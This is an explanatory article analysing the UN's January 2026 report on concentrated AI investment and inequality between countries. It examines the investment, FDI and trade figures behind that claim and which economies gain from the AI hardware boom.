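# The UN's January 2026 warning that concentrated AI investment deepens inequality

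## What does the UN report say about AI?

*World Economic Situation and Prospects* is the United Nations' yearly assessment of the world economy. The UN published the 2026 edition (the January report) on 8 January 2026. In it, UN economists wrote that artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies are setting off waves of investment, mostly in a few large economies, and that this concentration worsens disparities between countries. They also warned that technology shares could fall sharply and that AI could put some people out of work.

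### Who wrote it, and what most of it is about

The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) led the writing of *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026), in partnership with the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) and the UN's five regional commissions, which cover Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific, and Western Asia. Ingo Pitterle, a senior economist in the department, led the writing team, according to the acknowledgements. The forecasts draw on the department's World Economic Forecasting Model and on contributions from the regional commissions. The report uses data available up to 1 December 2025.

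The main forecast is for slow growth. UN DESA estimated that world output grew by 2.8% in 2025, and expected growth of 2.7% in 2026 and 2.9% in 2027, compared with an average of 3.2% a year in 2010–2019. For 2026 it expected 1.6% in developed economies and 4.2% in developing ones, a group that includes China and India. It expected 4.6% in the least developed countries (LDCs), an official UN list of the poorest and most vulnerable developing countries. That would be faster than in 2025 but well short of the Sustainable Development Goals' target of 7% a year.

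These totals weight each economy at market exchange rates. The report's first chapter, UN DESA's *Global Economic Outlook* (2026), also gives a world figure that adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. This gives fast-growing poorer economies more weight and raises the 2026 forecast to 3.1%. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights its headline figure the same way, so its October 2026 forecast of 3.1% matches the UN's adjusted figure, though it looks more optimistic next to the UN's 2.7%. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF accompanied its forecast with a warning that the AI boom and energy costs are widening economic divides.

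UN DESA's mid-year update, *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026), cut the January forecasts for global growth to 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027, after conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices. 程 (2026), in *2.6%！联合国贸发会议预测，2026年全球GDP增长将放缓*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that UNCTAD's October forecast for 2026 was 2.6%.

AI is a minor theme in the report. Tariffs, public debt and inflation get far more space, with all of chapter II given to inflation. This emphasis is understandable, since the average effective US tariff rate rose from 2.5% in 2024 to about 15% by November 2025, and interest payments took 29.9% of government revenue in Africa in 2025. Chapter I has short discussions of AI and productivity and of AI and jobs, a box on the electricity that data centres use, and scattered remarks on share prices and regulation. The press release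 (United Nations, 2026) opens with growth, tariffs and prices, and a preview of 6 January (United Nations, 2026) lists AI last among its five main points.

A month before the January report, a different UN body, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), published *The Next Great Divergence*, a report on how AI may widen inequality between countries. UNDP announced it in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025). The January report's argument about AI is much shorter.

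### The terms the argument depends on

"Investment" has several meanings here. Economists who measure national output use it to mean spending on lasting assets such as buildings, machines and software. *Capital spending* is the part that firms do, and in the AI boom it goes largely on data centres, chips and power equipment. *Private AI investment* is money that investors put into AI companies, and statisticians count it in the country where the company is based. If a fund puts $100 million into a start-up in California, all of it counts as American AI investment, even if the start-up spends half on engineers' pay and half on renting computers in Norway.

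*Foreign direct investment* (FDI) is cross-border investment that gives the investor lasting control or influence over a business. If a foreign company builds a data centre in Kenya, that is "greenfield" FDI, which creates a new facility. Buying an existing Kenyan firm is also FDI, but it mainly changes the ownership. FDI figures also change a good deal after publication. In January, UN DESA estimated that global FDI had fallen in 2025 for the third year in a row. On 20 January, UNCTAD's *Data centres are reshaping the global investment landscape* (2026) estimated that it had risen 14%, partly because of data centres. By October, UNCTAD's figure was a 6% rise, as 程 reported.

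*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because they and their firms make better use of what they have. *Total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, is an attempt to isolate the second cause. People hope AI will raise both measures, and productivity growth is the main source of higher average incomes over long periods.

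*Convergence* is the narrowing of income or productivity gaps when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. Suppose one country has an average income of $2,000 that grows by 4% a year, and another has an average income of $50,000 that grows by 1.5%. After a year, the richer country's average income has gone from 25 times the poorer one's to about 24.4 times, so the two have converged, even though the gap in dollars has grown by $670. UN DESA and most economists use the ratio, so a slowdown in convergence means that poorer countries are catching up more slowly, not necessarily that they are falling further behind.

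All of this concerns *inequality between countries*, meaning differences in their average incomes. *Inequality within countries* means income differences among people in the same country. AI could narrow one kind of inequality and widen the other. The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, is a useful measure of inequality within a country. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, who tend to be richer, so a falling labour share usually makes incomes less equal.

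### From investment to inequality

UN DESA argues that a few countries attract most AI investment and may therefore get most of the gains, which would widen the gaps between countries. High share prices and threats to jobs add further risks. UN DESA measures the investment but infers its effect on inequality.

UN DESA, citing Maslej and colleagues, reports that corporate investment in AI rose from $87 billion in 2022 to $93.1 billion in 2023 and $150.6 billion in 2024. The United States accounted for roughly 72.5% of the 2024 total.

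UN DESA writes only that concentrated investment in AI "suggests" concentrated gains. The inference is reasonable, since countries that are home to AI companies stand to collect much of the profit and their other firms may adopt the technology sooner, but chapter I contains no estimate of how AI's benefits divide among countries. It does show that countries are unequally prepared: in 2023, 64% of developed countries had a national AI strategy, against 30% of developing countries and 12% of the least developed countries. Having a strategy, however, is weak evidence of who will gain. The chapter also reports that trade in AI-related goods grew by 20% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which suggests that the gains are spread more widely, because some of what American companies spend becomes income for the countries that make the equipment.

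UN DESA cites studies in which AI tools made people more efficient at customer service, professional writing and software development, but adds that effects on whole economies are not yet clearly visible. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.7% over ten years, and Arnon, whom it calls more optimistic, who expects a productivity gain of about 1.5% by 2035. A gain of 1.5% over a decade is about 0.15 percentage points a year, while developing economies grew 2.8 points faster than developed ones in 2025 (in total output, not output per person). Even if rich countries kept the whole gain, it would only slightly affect how fast poorer countries catch up. Both forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026 and may prove too low. But if AI's gains are as modest as these sources expect, dividing them unequally will not change the gap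 between countries very much, which weakens UN DESA's warning.

UN DESA reports that convergence between developing and developed economies "slowed markedly" in 2022–2025 compared with the previous two decades. Growth in income per person weakened in developing economies, above all in LDCs and countries in conflict, and picked up slightly in developed ones. UN DESA does not attribute this to AI, and the timing would make that hard, because the slowdown includes years before AI investment jumped in 2024. Poorer countries were already catching up more slowly when the AI boom began, which is a reason to worry about its effects but doesn't show what they are.

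For AI's effects within countries, UN DESA relies on other people's research. It cites Acemoglu on how AI and automation may reduce labour's share of income and raise returns to capital. It finds the overall effect on jobs "relatively modest" so far. One warning sign comes from American payroll records, in which employment of workers aged 22–25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while it rose for other age groups. The report's box on data centres cites a study projecting that AI alone could raise average electricity prices between 2025 and 2030 by 8.6% in the United States, 5.6% in China and 3.6% in Europe. Poorer households feel such increases most because they cannot easily cut their electricity use.

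The ratio of US share prices to company earnings was well above its average since 2000, which poses a financial risk. Whether prices will fall, and how far the damage would spread if they did, is a matter of judgment.

### How firmly the UN puts it

The best-known and strongest sentence on the subject is in the executive summary, where UN DESA groups AI with clean energy technologies, digital infrastructure and critical minerals (metals such as copper that electronics and batteries need). It writes that investment in all of these is heavily concentrated in a few major economies, and that this concentration is worsening disparities. UN DESA presents this as a current fact, without "may" or "could". The claim is odd for minerals, because chapter I names Chile, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia among the places receiving new investment in extraction and processing.

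*World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* is more careful when it discusses AI by itself. The press release is somewhat firmer than chapter I, using "likely" where the chapter uses "may" or "could". UN DESA's opening statement for the press conference, *Introductory Remarks at WESP 2026 New York launch* (2026), describes a worry that AI could deepen inequality.

| Place | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
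| Executive summary, on the outlook (UN DESA) | AI, clean energy, digital infrastructure and critical minerals | "exacerbating existing disparities" |
| Executive summary, on AI (UN DESA) | AI | divergences between countries "are likely to emerge" |
| Chapter I, opening (UN DESA) | AI | benefits "may be unevenly distributed" |
| Chapter I, on investment (UN DESA) | AI | gains "could be unevenly distributed" |
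| Press release (United Nations) | AI | gains "likely to be unevenly distributed" |
| Launch remarks (UN DESA) | AI | potential to deepen inequalities is "a serious concern" |

Chapter I is the fairest guide to what the economists believed they could support, because they present their evidence there. In condensing the report, the executive summary states a possibility as fact and applies it to four different industries.

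In his foreword, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that rapid investment in AI shows the technology's great potential but is also creating fears of a "financial bubble" whose effects could spread through the world economy. He said nothing there about AI's gains going to a few countries, although he wrote more generally that some vulnerable economies face reduced access to markets, finance and technology.

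### The launch and the press

Navid Hanif, Shantanu Mukherjee and Pitterle of UN DESA presented the report in New York on 8 January (UN Web TV, *Launch of The World Economic Situation and Prospects report 2026*). Asked about AI and inequality, Pitterle replied that AI investment, in data centres for example, clusters in certain places and industries. The benefits might then be "very much focused in specific countries", he said, and in particular segments within them. He and Mukherjee, who directs UN DESA's economic analysis division, urged governments to invest in people's skills so that more countries could share the gains. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *UN economists* (2026), a machine-written summary of the briefing, so the quotation may not be exact. If it is close, Pitterle described unequal benefits as a risk, as he and his colleagues had in chapter I.

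Most of the coverage focused on the wider economy rather than AI. FBC News' *UN predicts world economic growth to slip to 2.7% in 2026* (2026) led with the growth forecast, and SDG Knowledge Hub's *DESA report reveals unexpected resilience of global economy* (2026) led with the economy's resilience. UN News' *Global economy shows signs of steady but subdued growth* (2026) also led with the economy and mentioned AI's uneven gains well down the page. Raja's *UN* (2026), a long article for the Third World Network, led with growth and tariffs and kept the word "may" in the sentence about AI.

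The Indian outlet Firstpost focused on AI and made the claim much stronger. Its headline ended "only a few countries are capturing gains, UN warns". *AI investment is reshaping world economy* (Firstpost, 2026) opens by saying that AI is already largely driving both investment and productivity worldwide, and that a handful of advanced economies are already taking the benefits. UN DESA had evidence that investment was concentrated, but it had found no clear effect of AI on the productivity of whole economies, so it could hardly have found that a few countries had captured productivity gains. Firstpost also tied India's strong investment growth to digital infrastructure for "AI-enabled production and data systems". In chapter I, UN DESA attributes that growth to public spending on physical and digital infrastructure, defence and renewable energy, and does not mention AI.

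## How concentrated is AI investment, and what do the UN's figures measure?

UN DESA bases its claim that AI investment is concentrated mainly on one chart covering 2022–2024 and on the US share of the 2024 total, roughly 72.5% of $150.6 billion. That share is about $109 billion, or $320 for each of some 340 million US residents. The other $41 billion is about $5 for each of the 7.8 billion people elsewhere.

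The American lead is larger in newer data. But the chart covers only money that AI companies raised from investors, so it leaves out most of what technology firms spend on data centres.

### Where the figures come from

UN DESA credits the chart to "Maslej and others", meaning the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes this collection of statistics every year. The investment data come from Quid, a company that tracks more than 8 million firms with software that searches news reports, company records and patent databases.

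Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives two totals for AI investment in 2024. *Corporate investment*, at $252.3 billion, combines mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, public share offerings and private investment. *Private investment*, at $150.8 billion, covers only funding rounds, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. American companies raised $109.1 billion of the private investment.

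The UN figure of $150.6 billion is therefore private investment, and the chart's title, "Global corporate investment in artificial intelligence", is wrong by the source's own definitions. UN DESA's phrase in the text, "corporate AI spending", is less accurate still, because a start-up that raises $2 billion in December may take three years to spend it. The narrower total was still the better one to use, because it leaves out mergers, which mostly change who owns a company. The largest AI deal of 2022 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), for example, was the $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance Communications, an existing American software company.

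The chart also overstates growth, because the three bars do not cover the same countries. The 2022 figure of $87 billion is the sum of the 15 countries that Stanford HAI listed that year, when its world total was $91.9 billion. The 2023 figure is the sum of the 15 countries listed in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which gave a world total of $96.0 billion. The 2024 figure covers nearly the whole world. Quid also keeps adding companies to its database and revising earlier years upwards, so figures from different editions should not be combined in one series. The UN's figures show investment growing by 62% between 2023 and 2024, while Stanford HAI found growth of 44.5% when it measured both years on the same basis.

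The newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), extends the series to 2025. The US shares in the table below are calculated from the totals and growth rates in the last two editions.

| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Corporate" AI investment (UN DESA) | 87.0 | 93.1 | 150.6 | – |
| Private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | 113.0 | 104.3 | 151.5 | 344.7 |
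| Corporate AI investment, including mergers (Stanford HAI) | 253.3 | 201.0 | 253.0 | 581.7 |
| US share of private AI investment | 54% | 69% | 72% | 83% |

These corrections barely change the 72.5% figure, but they do change the trend leading up to it. Private AI investment fell in 2023, whereas the UN chart shows it rising. The US share jumped that year because investment grew in the United States while falling elsewhere. Stanford HAI reported a rise of 22% in the United States, and falls of 44% in China and 14% in the European Union and United Kingdom. In 2025 the US share rose even though investment elsewhere also grew, by about 40%, because American investment grew by 160%.

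### Money raised by AI companies

By 2025 the gap was much wider than in the January report. American companies raised $285.9 billion, or about $840 per US resident, while companies everywhere else raised $58.8 billion, or about $7 per person. China came second with $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom third with $5.9 billion, while India raised $4.1 billion. China and India have over a third of the world's people but received less than 5% of the investment. No African or Latin American country was among the 15 largest recipients, and all the countries outside that group received about $9 billion combined.

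AI investment is just as concentrated within the United States. Stanford HAI attributes $218 billion of the 2025 total to California, nearly four times what all foreign AI companies raised combined. More than half of the states received less than $100 million each, so few people live in a state where investment is close to the U.S. average of $840 per resident.

A few very large deals account for much of this. Investors made 28 deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before, and OpenAI's $40 billion round was equal to almost 12% of the world total. The United States had 56% of newly funded AI companies but 83% of the money. So founders in other countries are starting a fair number of AI companies, but they rarely raise enough to build the largest AI models.

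A few large entries can distort a country's figures, especially if the country is small. In the 2022 data, about a third of China's private AI investment came from funding rounds by two electric-car makers, GAC Aion and Hozon. Argentina ranked tenth that year almost entirely because of one $1.5 billion entry for Uali, a drone company, which may be a mistake because the sum is so large for such a firm. The $1.5 million minimum must also exclude many small companies, which probably matters most in poor countries. These problems are too small to explain a gap of $227 billion, but they make year-to-year changes in any one small country's figures nearly meaningless.

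The largest known omission is government money, especially in China. Chinese authorities invest through "guidance funds", which aim to make profits and advance state priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment it records for China in 2013–2025. Private investment in the United States over that later period was nearly six times China's. Adding the guidance funds to China's total, and the $20.4 billion that Stanford HAI counts in American public contracts and grants to the US total, lowers the ratio to about two and a half to one. The comparison is rough, since the periods differ and some companies may have taken state and private money in the same round, but it suggests that private investment alone makes China look much further behind than it is.

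The performance of Chinese AI models also shows that a country's share of private investment is a poor guide to its share of AI capability. The best Chinese model in March 2026 trailed the best American one by less than three percentage points, although the United States had 23 times as much private investment (The Next Web, 2026, reporting on the AI Index). Chinese developers may be getting more from each dollar, or drawing on money that Quid does not count. Either way, if investment is a poor guide to capability, it is also a doubtful guide to how the benefits will be divided.

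The figures also omit investors' nationality. SoftBank, a Japanese company, led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, but the whole round counts as American investment. If OpenAI prospers, part of the profit will go to Japan.

### What technology firms spend themselves

Figures for private AI investment cover money that AI companies raise from investors, so they exclude a data centre that Google builds out of its profits. This kind of capital spending pays for most of the physical equipment of the AI boom. Stanford HAI tracks it for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, and finds that it has more than doubled since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

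Its figure for Google in 2025, more than $150 billion, is probably too high, because Google's parent company Alphabet told investors that October to expect $91–93 billion. Even the lower amount is about 1.5 times what all AI companies outside the United States raised that year. Not all of this spending is for AI, since the same data centres also run search, video and ordinary cloud services, and the companies do not cleanly separate AI spending from the rest.

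Adding this spending to private investment would count some money twice. Suppose investors give an AI company $10 billion, the company pays $6 billion of it to rent computing power, and the cloud provider uses the rent to build a data centre. The $6 billion is then counted first as private investment and again as capital spending. The overlap is large in practice. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, according to data from the research group Epoch AI that Stanford HAI reproduces, and most of this was rent for cloud capacity.

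The budgets of five American companies are also not enough to calculate the US share of the world total, because Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, governments and telecoms firms build data centres too. The budgets do show that each of the five can spend more on equipment in a year than all the AI companies on some continents can raise.

UN DESA found that AI-related infrastructure drove overall investment growth in the United States in 2025. In the euro area the gains were in software and research, and in Japan they were in machinery for exporters. China's fixed-asset investment shrank over the first three quarters of the year because of its property slump, so the decline is a poor measure of its AI spending.

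In January UN DESA thought that American firms might have bought AI equipment early to avoid tariffs, and that spending could therefore dip in 2026. By May it described AI-driven investment as strong. Partly for that reason, its mid-year update kept the 2026 growth forecast for the United States at 2.0%. It cut the European Union's forecast from 1.3% to 1.1%. Companies have also announced spending for years ahead. Google has promised $40 billion for data centres in Texas through 2027. The partners in Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, a range wide enough to suggest that such plans are not firm.

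### Where the computing power is, and who owns it

The AI Index counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, according to Whale Alert's *Stanford HAI 2026 US still leads in models data centers and investment* (2026). This count is a weak measure because a modest building full of company email servers counts the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Electrical capacity is a better measure. Stanford HAI puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about New York state's peak demand. A breakdown of that capacity by country and owner would be the most useful evidence on concentration, but the January report doesn't include one.

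Cross-border projects give a partial picture of where new data centres are going. Companies announced more than $270 billion of foreign data-centre projects in 2025, over a fifth of the value of all greenfield FDI projects, according to an UNCTAD text republished by eTrade for all. UNCTAD singled out France, the United States and South Korea. Daily News Egypt's *Africa FDI drops one-third in 2025 despite Egypt’s resilience as top host* reports that most of the value was in developed markets. These figures understate the American share of all construction because they exclude data centres that American companies build at home.

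France's place near the top shows how much the choice of measure can matter. French AI companies raised $4.4 billion in 2025, less than 2% of what American ones raised. But the value of greenfield projects announced in France grew sixfold in the first half of that year, an increase UN DESA links partly to AI.

India is an even clearer case. In December 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure there, and Amazon promised more than $35 billion by 2030 for AI and logistics. The two pledges are worth almost 13 times what Indian AI companies raised in 2025, though they cover several years and Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery. A map of data centres would show India as a growing centre of AI investment, even though these buildings belong to US companies. Germany is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Google plans to invest $6.4 billion there in 2026–2029, while German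 AI companies raised $3.9 billion in 2025.

Ownership matters because the owner sets the price of computing power, decides which customers come first and keeps the profit. The host country gets the construction work, some permanent jobs, any tax revenue it has not waived, and some legal control over what happens on its territory.

Gulf states host AI infrastructure and also own stakes in it abroad. The $2.0 billion that Saudi AI companies raised in 2025 understates the kingdom's role, because HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, also agreed with Amazon's cloud division on a $5 billion infrastructure project in the country. MGX's part in Stargate gives Abu Dhabi a stake in data centres in the United States. Countries with large state funds can invest in AI at home or abroad, an option that few developing countries have.

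In China, location and ownership largely coincide, because Chinese companies and state funds finance much of the country's AI industry. China therefore looks weak when only private investment is counted and considerably stronger when state money is included. India and Germany look stronger as hosts of AI projects than as owners of them. The United States raises the most money, its technology firms have very large capital budgets, and American cloud companies are behind many of the largest projects abroad. The choice of measure makes little difference for most poor countries, because they raise a small share of the money and attract few of the large projects.

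The executive summary's phrase "a few major economies" is therefore a fair description of AI investment, but it understates the concentration of private investment, most of which was in one economy in 2025.

### Has AI drawn foreign investment away from poorer countries?

Unequal investment in AI would do more harm if it displaced other projects. UN DESA does not say this is happening, but the FDI figures in chapter I could easily suggest it. In the first half of 2025, the value of greenfield projects announced in developed economies rose by 48%. It doubled in the United States, where semiconductors and data centres made up more than half of the value of investment projects. Over the same period, FDI inflows to Africa fell by 42%, and greenfield manufacturing investment in developing economies fell by 26%.

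The African figure is the least informative of these. UN DESA itself notes that one huge urban development project in Egypt had made inflows unusually high in 2024, and that without it the fall was 8%. The rise in developed economies also came from larger projects, since the number of new investment projects there, including internationally financed infrastructure, dropped by about 20%.

Later data have narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries. In January 2026 UNCTAD estimated that FDI inflows in 2025 had risen by 43% in developed economies and fallen by 2% in developing ones, figures that eTrade for all republished. Much of the apparent boom had little to do with building anything, since more than $140 billion of the worldwide increase was money passing through financial centres, according to Daily FT's *Global investment growth resumes, with finance leading rebound* (2026). Multinational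 companies often route funds through these centres for tax or legal reasons, and the same money can count as FDI more than once.

With fuller data, UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in FDI at 11% in developed economies and finds a 2% increase, not a decrease, in developing ones. This revision narrows the gap between their growth rates from 45 percentage points to 9. Developing economies received $901 billion, about 55% of the $1,624 billion world total reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Global direct investment on the rise, driven by data centres* (2026). FDI as a whole is thus far less concentrated in rich countries than private AI investment, although UNCTAD found that the top 20 host economies still received more than 80% of FDI.

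Africa's inflows fell by about a third over the full year, and the causes that Daily News Egypt reports are mostly unrelated to AI. The Egyptian project still makes the fall from 2024 look larger. South Africa's inflows were minus $6 billion, after the mining company Anglo American gave up a $7.2 billion holding in a platinum producer. Inflows to Mozambique rose by 80% as work on natural gas projects sped up.

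AI has displaced other investment only if the money, equipment or corporate attention that went into data centres would otherwise have gone into something like a factory in Kenya. The best evidence for this is the changing mix of projects. Semiconductors, AI, clean energy and critical minerals, which UNCTAD groups as strategic sectors, rose from 16% of the value of greenfield projects in 2020 to 44% in 2025, so the share of everything else fell from 84% to 56%.

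Investment in all other sectors may still have grown even though their share fell. It did if the total value of projects rose by more than half between 2020 and 2025, which is quite possible because the pandemic had depressed investment in 2020. The group whose share rose also includes clean energy and minerals, so AI does not explain all of its growth.

The 26% fall in developing countries' manufacturing projects is harder to dismiss, but tariffs explain it more directly than AI does. The United States was raising import duties steeply in those months, to around 40% for some of the least developed countries, and UN DESA found that light manufacturing, such as textiles and clothing, suffered most. Companies have good reason to postpone building a factory when they don't know what duty its goods will face. Data centres and clothing factories are also mostly built by different companies, and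 the largest data centre builders pay for much of their construction out of their own profits.

AI investment may still have displaced some other investment. AI projects in a few developing countries may have held up the total for developing countries while other kinds of investment shrank. According to UNCTAD, much of the worldwide increase in FDI in 2025 came from a small number of megaprojects, especially in AI infrastructure, so FDI would have been considerably weaker without them. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise the cost of finance for other borrowers, which a single year of FDI data would not show.

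On present evidence, though, other investment was weak mostly for reasons unrelated to the growth in AI investment. UNCTAD estimated in January that three quarters of the least developed countries had stagnant or falling inflows. These countries had never attracted much investment in technology, so there was little of it for richer countries to take. They struggle to attract foreign investment because the fastest-growing kind needs reliable power, fast networks and large customers, which many of them lack, and because tariffs have made the clothing factories they used to attract a riskier investment.

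## Which other countries gain or lose income from the AI boom?

When an American company builds a data centre, the whole cost counts as investment in the United States, but much of the money becomes income elsewhere because most of the equipment comes from abroad, mainly Asia. The boom has therefore raised growth in Taiwan and South Korea, and in some middle-income countries such as Malaysia and Viet Nam. The poorest countries sell very little into this supply chain except metals.

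### Where a data-centre dollar goes

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces. If a company in Texas buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, US statisticians add $100,000 to investment and subtract $100,000 for the import, so US GDP doesn't change. Taiwan's GDP rises by $100,000 minus the cost of any imported parts.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, puts American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports: close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. Those shares imply that between 7% and 19% of the extra spending goes on construction and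 the rest on equipment.

Furman put these numbers into the model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting and found that the data centre building boom by itself had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which make American households richer and more willing to spend, added about as much again, bringing the total to about 0.6%.

Furman stresses that this result comes from one model. He assumed the import shares, although he thinks the trade data suggest even higher ones, and he leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimated that data centres and related spending had already made US GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025, when the boom was smaller. They also counted software and research, which American workers largely produce, so their estimate is a better guide to AI investment as a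 whole, while Furman's is better for data centres and their equipment.

Some of the money spent on imports goes to American companies, however, because they design many of the chips. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer buys processors from Nvidia, the American chip designer, for $60 and uses them in a server that it sells to a US cloud company for $100. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% in its 2025 financial year, so it would keep about $45 of the $60 after paying the Taiwanese and Korean firms that make the parts. US customs would record a $100 import, but nearly half of the money would go to an American company. Furman's 75% is a share of purchases, so it probably overstates what other countries earn.

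The split also changes with prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that memory chips have become more expensive. This shifts more of each dollar towards memory makers, and two of the three largest, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean. Furman's split leaves out electricity because it is a running cost rather than an investment. Most of the money spent on electricity goes to power companies and fuel suppliers in the country where the data centre is.

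### What the trade figures measure

The World Trade Organization (WTO) keeps a list of *AI-enabling goods*, which includes semiconductors, servers, the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and some raw materials. The January report found that AI-related trade grew 20% in the first half of 2025, and growth has since accelerated. The WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, put it at 31% for 2025 as a whole and 67% for the first half of 2026 (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*, Associated Press).

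In its mid-year update, UN DESA attributed nearly half of the 2025 growth in the value of goods trade to AI-enabling goods. The WTO estimated their contribution at 42% for that year, according to slides on the website of Development Asia (2026), and 47% for the first half of 2026. These goods make up only about 15% of world goods trade.

All of these figures are monetary values, and prices have risen a great deal. The value of goods trade grew by 15% in the first half of 2026, according to 冯 (2026), in *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限*, while the WTO's main measure, which tracks volumes, grew by only 3.5%. The IMF likewise found that trade in AI hardware has grown so fast relative to the world economy more because of higher prices than larger quantities. Higher prices raise sellers' income, but buyers get no extra computing power for the money.

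The WTO's estimates are also hard to compare over time, although they clearly show that AI-enabling trade has grown fast. In spring 2026 the WTO estimated that this trade grew 21.9% in 2025, and by October it had raised the estimate to 31%. The October figures imply that these goods made up about 10.5% of goods trade in early 2025, but in autumn 2025 the WTO had put the share at 15%, as Investment Executive reported. The WTO may have shortened its list of AI-enabling goods or revised the data.

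Export figures also count the full value of a product each time it crosses a border. A $1,000 Korean memory chip might go to Taiwan to join a processor, then to Mexico as part of a circuit board, and finally to Texas inside a finished server. Trade statistics would count that $1,000 three times, and Mexico's recorded exports would far exceed what Mexican workers and firms earned. Many of these components go into phones, cars and office computers, so not all of this trade is for AI.

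### The countries that supply the hardware

Asia accounts for 62% of trade in AI-enabling goods, according to eTrade for all. The IMF measured a narrower category, AI computing hardware, by net trade (exports minus imports), which removes much of the double counting. By that measure, Taiwan and South Korea alone supply 62% of the hardware, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). The United States and China together took more than 75% of net imports in 2025.

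China is a large buyer of AI computing hardware, but UN DESA found that AI-related trade was also supporting its exports into early 2026. China may sell components and other electronics while buying more advanced chips than it sells.

The table below gives the IMF's October 2026 growth figures, as IANS and Fortune reported them, except for Singapore's, which is its government's August forecast. Fortune (2026) attributed that forecast partly to AI-related industries and exports.

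| Economy | Growth in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Main part in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 8.8% | 10.7% | Advanced chips and servers |
| Viet Nam | – | 8.4% | Electronics |
| Malaysia | – | 5.2% | Chip assembly, testing and packaging |
| Singapore | – | 4.5–5.5% | Chips; regional base for cloud companies |
| China | 5.0% | 4.5% | Electronics; net buyer of AI hardware |
| South Korea | 1.1% | 3.3% | Memory chips |

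The IMF's forecasting errors are better evidence of AI's contribution than growth rates alone, because some countries, such as Viet Nam, were growing quickly before the boom. In the first quarter of 2026, the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the IMF's April forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%, despite its dependence on energy from the Middle East.

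The comparison is fair because the IMF chose these four countries for their exports, not their growth. The Star's *Riding on AI boom* (2026) quotes the IMF's explanation that the figures are annualised, so 4.4 points is only about 1.1% of one quarter's output. The forecasting error also measures only the difference between the outcome and the IMF's forecast, which already included some growth from AI.

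Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, that by October the IMF had raised its forecasts for several hardware suppliers, including Mexico. UN DESA classes South Korea as developed, but Malaysia, Mexico, Thailand and Viet Nam as developing. The gains in these developing countries are the best evidence against a simple version of the UN's warning, in which investment in rich countries benefits only rich countries.

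GDP growth can overstate how much of this money residents keep. Foreign investors own most of the shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and foreign companies run many of the electronics plants in Malaysia and Viet Nam. Part of the profit therefore goes abroad. GDP growth can also understate the gains of countries that sell scarce parts. If South Korea sold the same number of memory chips at twice the price, its inflation-adjusted GDP would stay the same, but the country could afford many more imports.

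The IMF also found that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Fortune. AI exports probably explain some of the drop, but so does the war in the Middle East. Economies that shrink because of the war reduce total world growth, so fewer countries are needed to reach 95% of it. The number could therefore have fallen quite far without any AI boom.

### What the poorest countries sell

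According to the IMF, the worst-placed countries are those that import their energy and have few ties to the technology industry, including many low-income countries. They pay more for fuel without the extra exports that have protected South Korea. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% higher than the year before.

In May, UN DESA cut its growth forecasts for the least developed countries from 4.6% to 4.4% for 2026, and from 5.0% to 4.4% for 2027. It attributed the 2026 cut to fuel, which most of these countries must import because they cannot refine their own. AI did not cause this loss, and has widened the gap between these countries and the hardware exporters mainly by helping the exporters.

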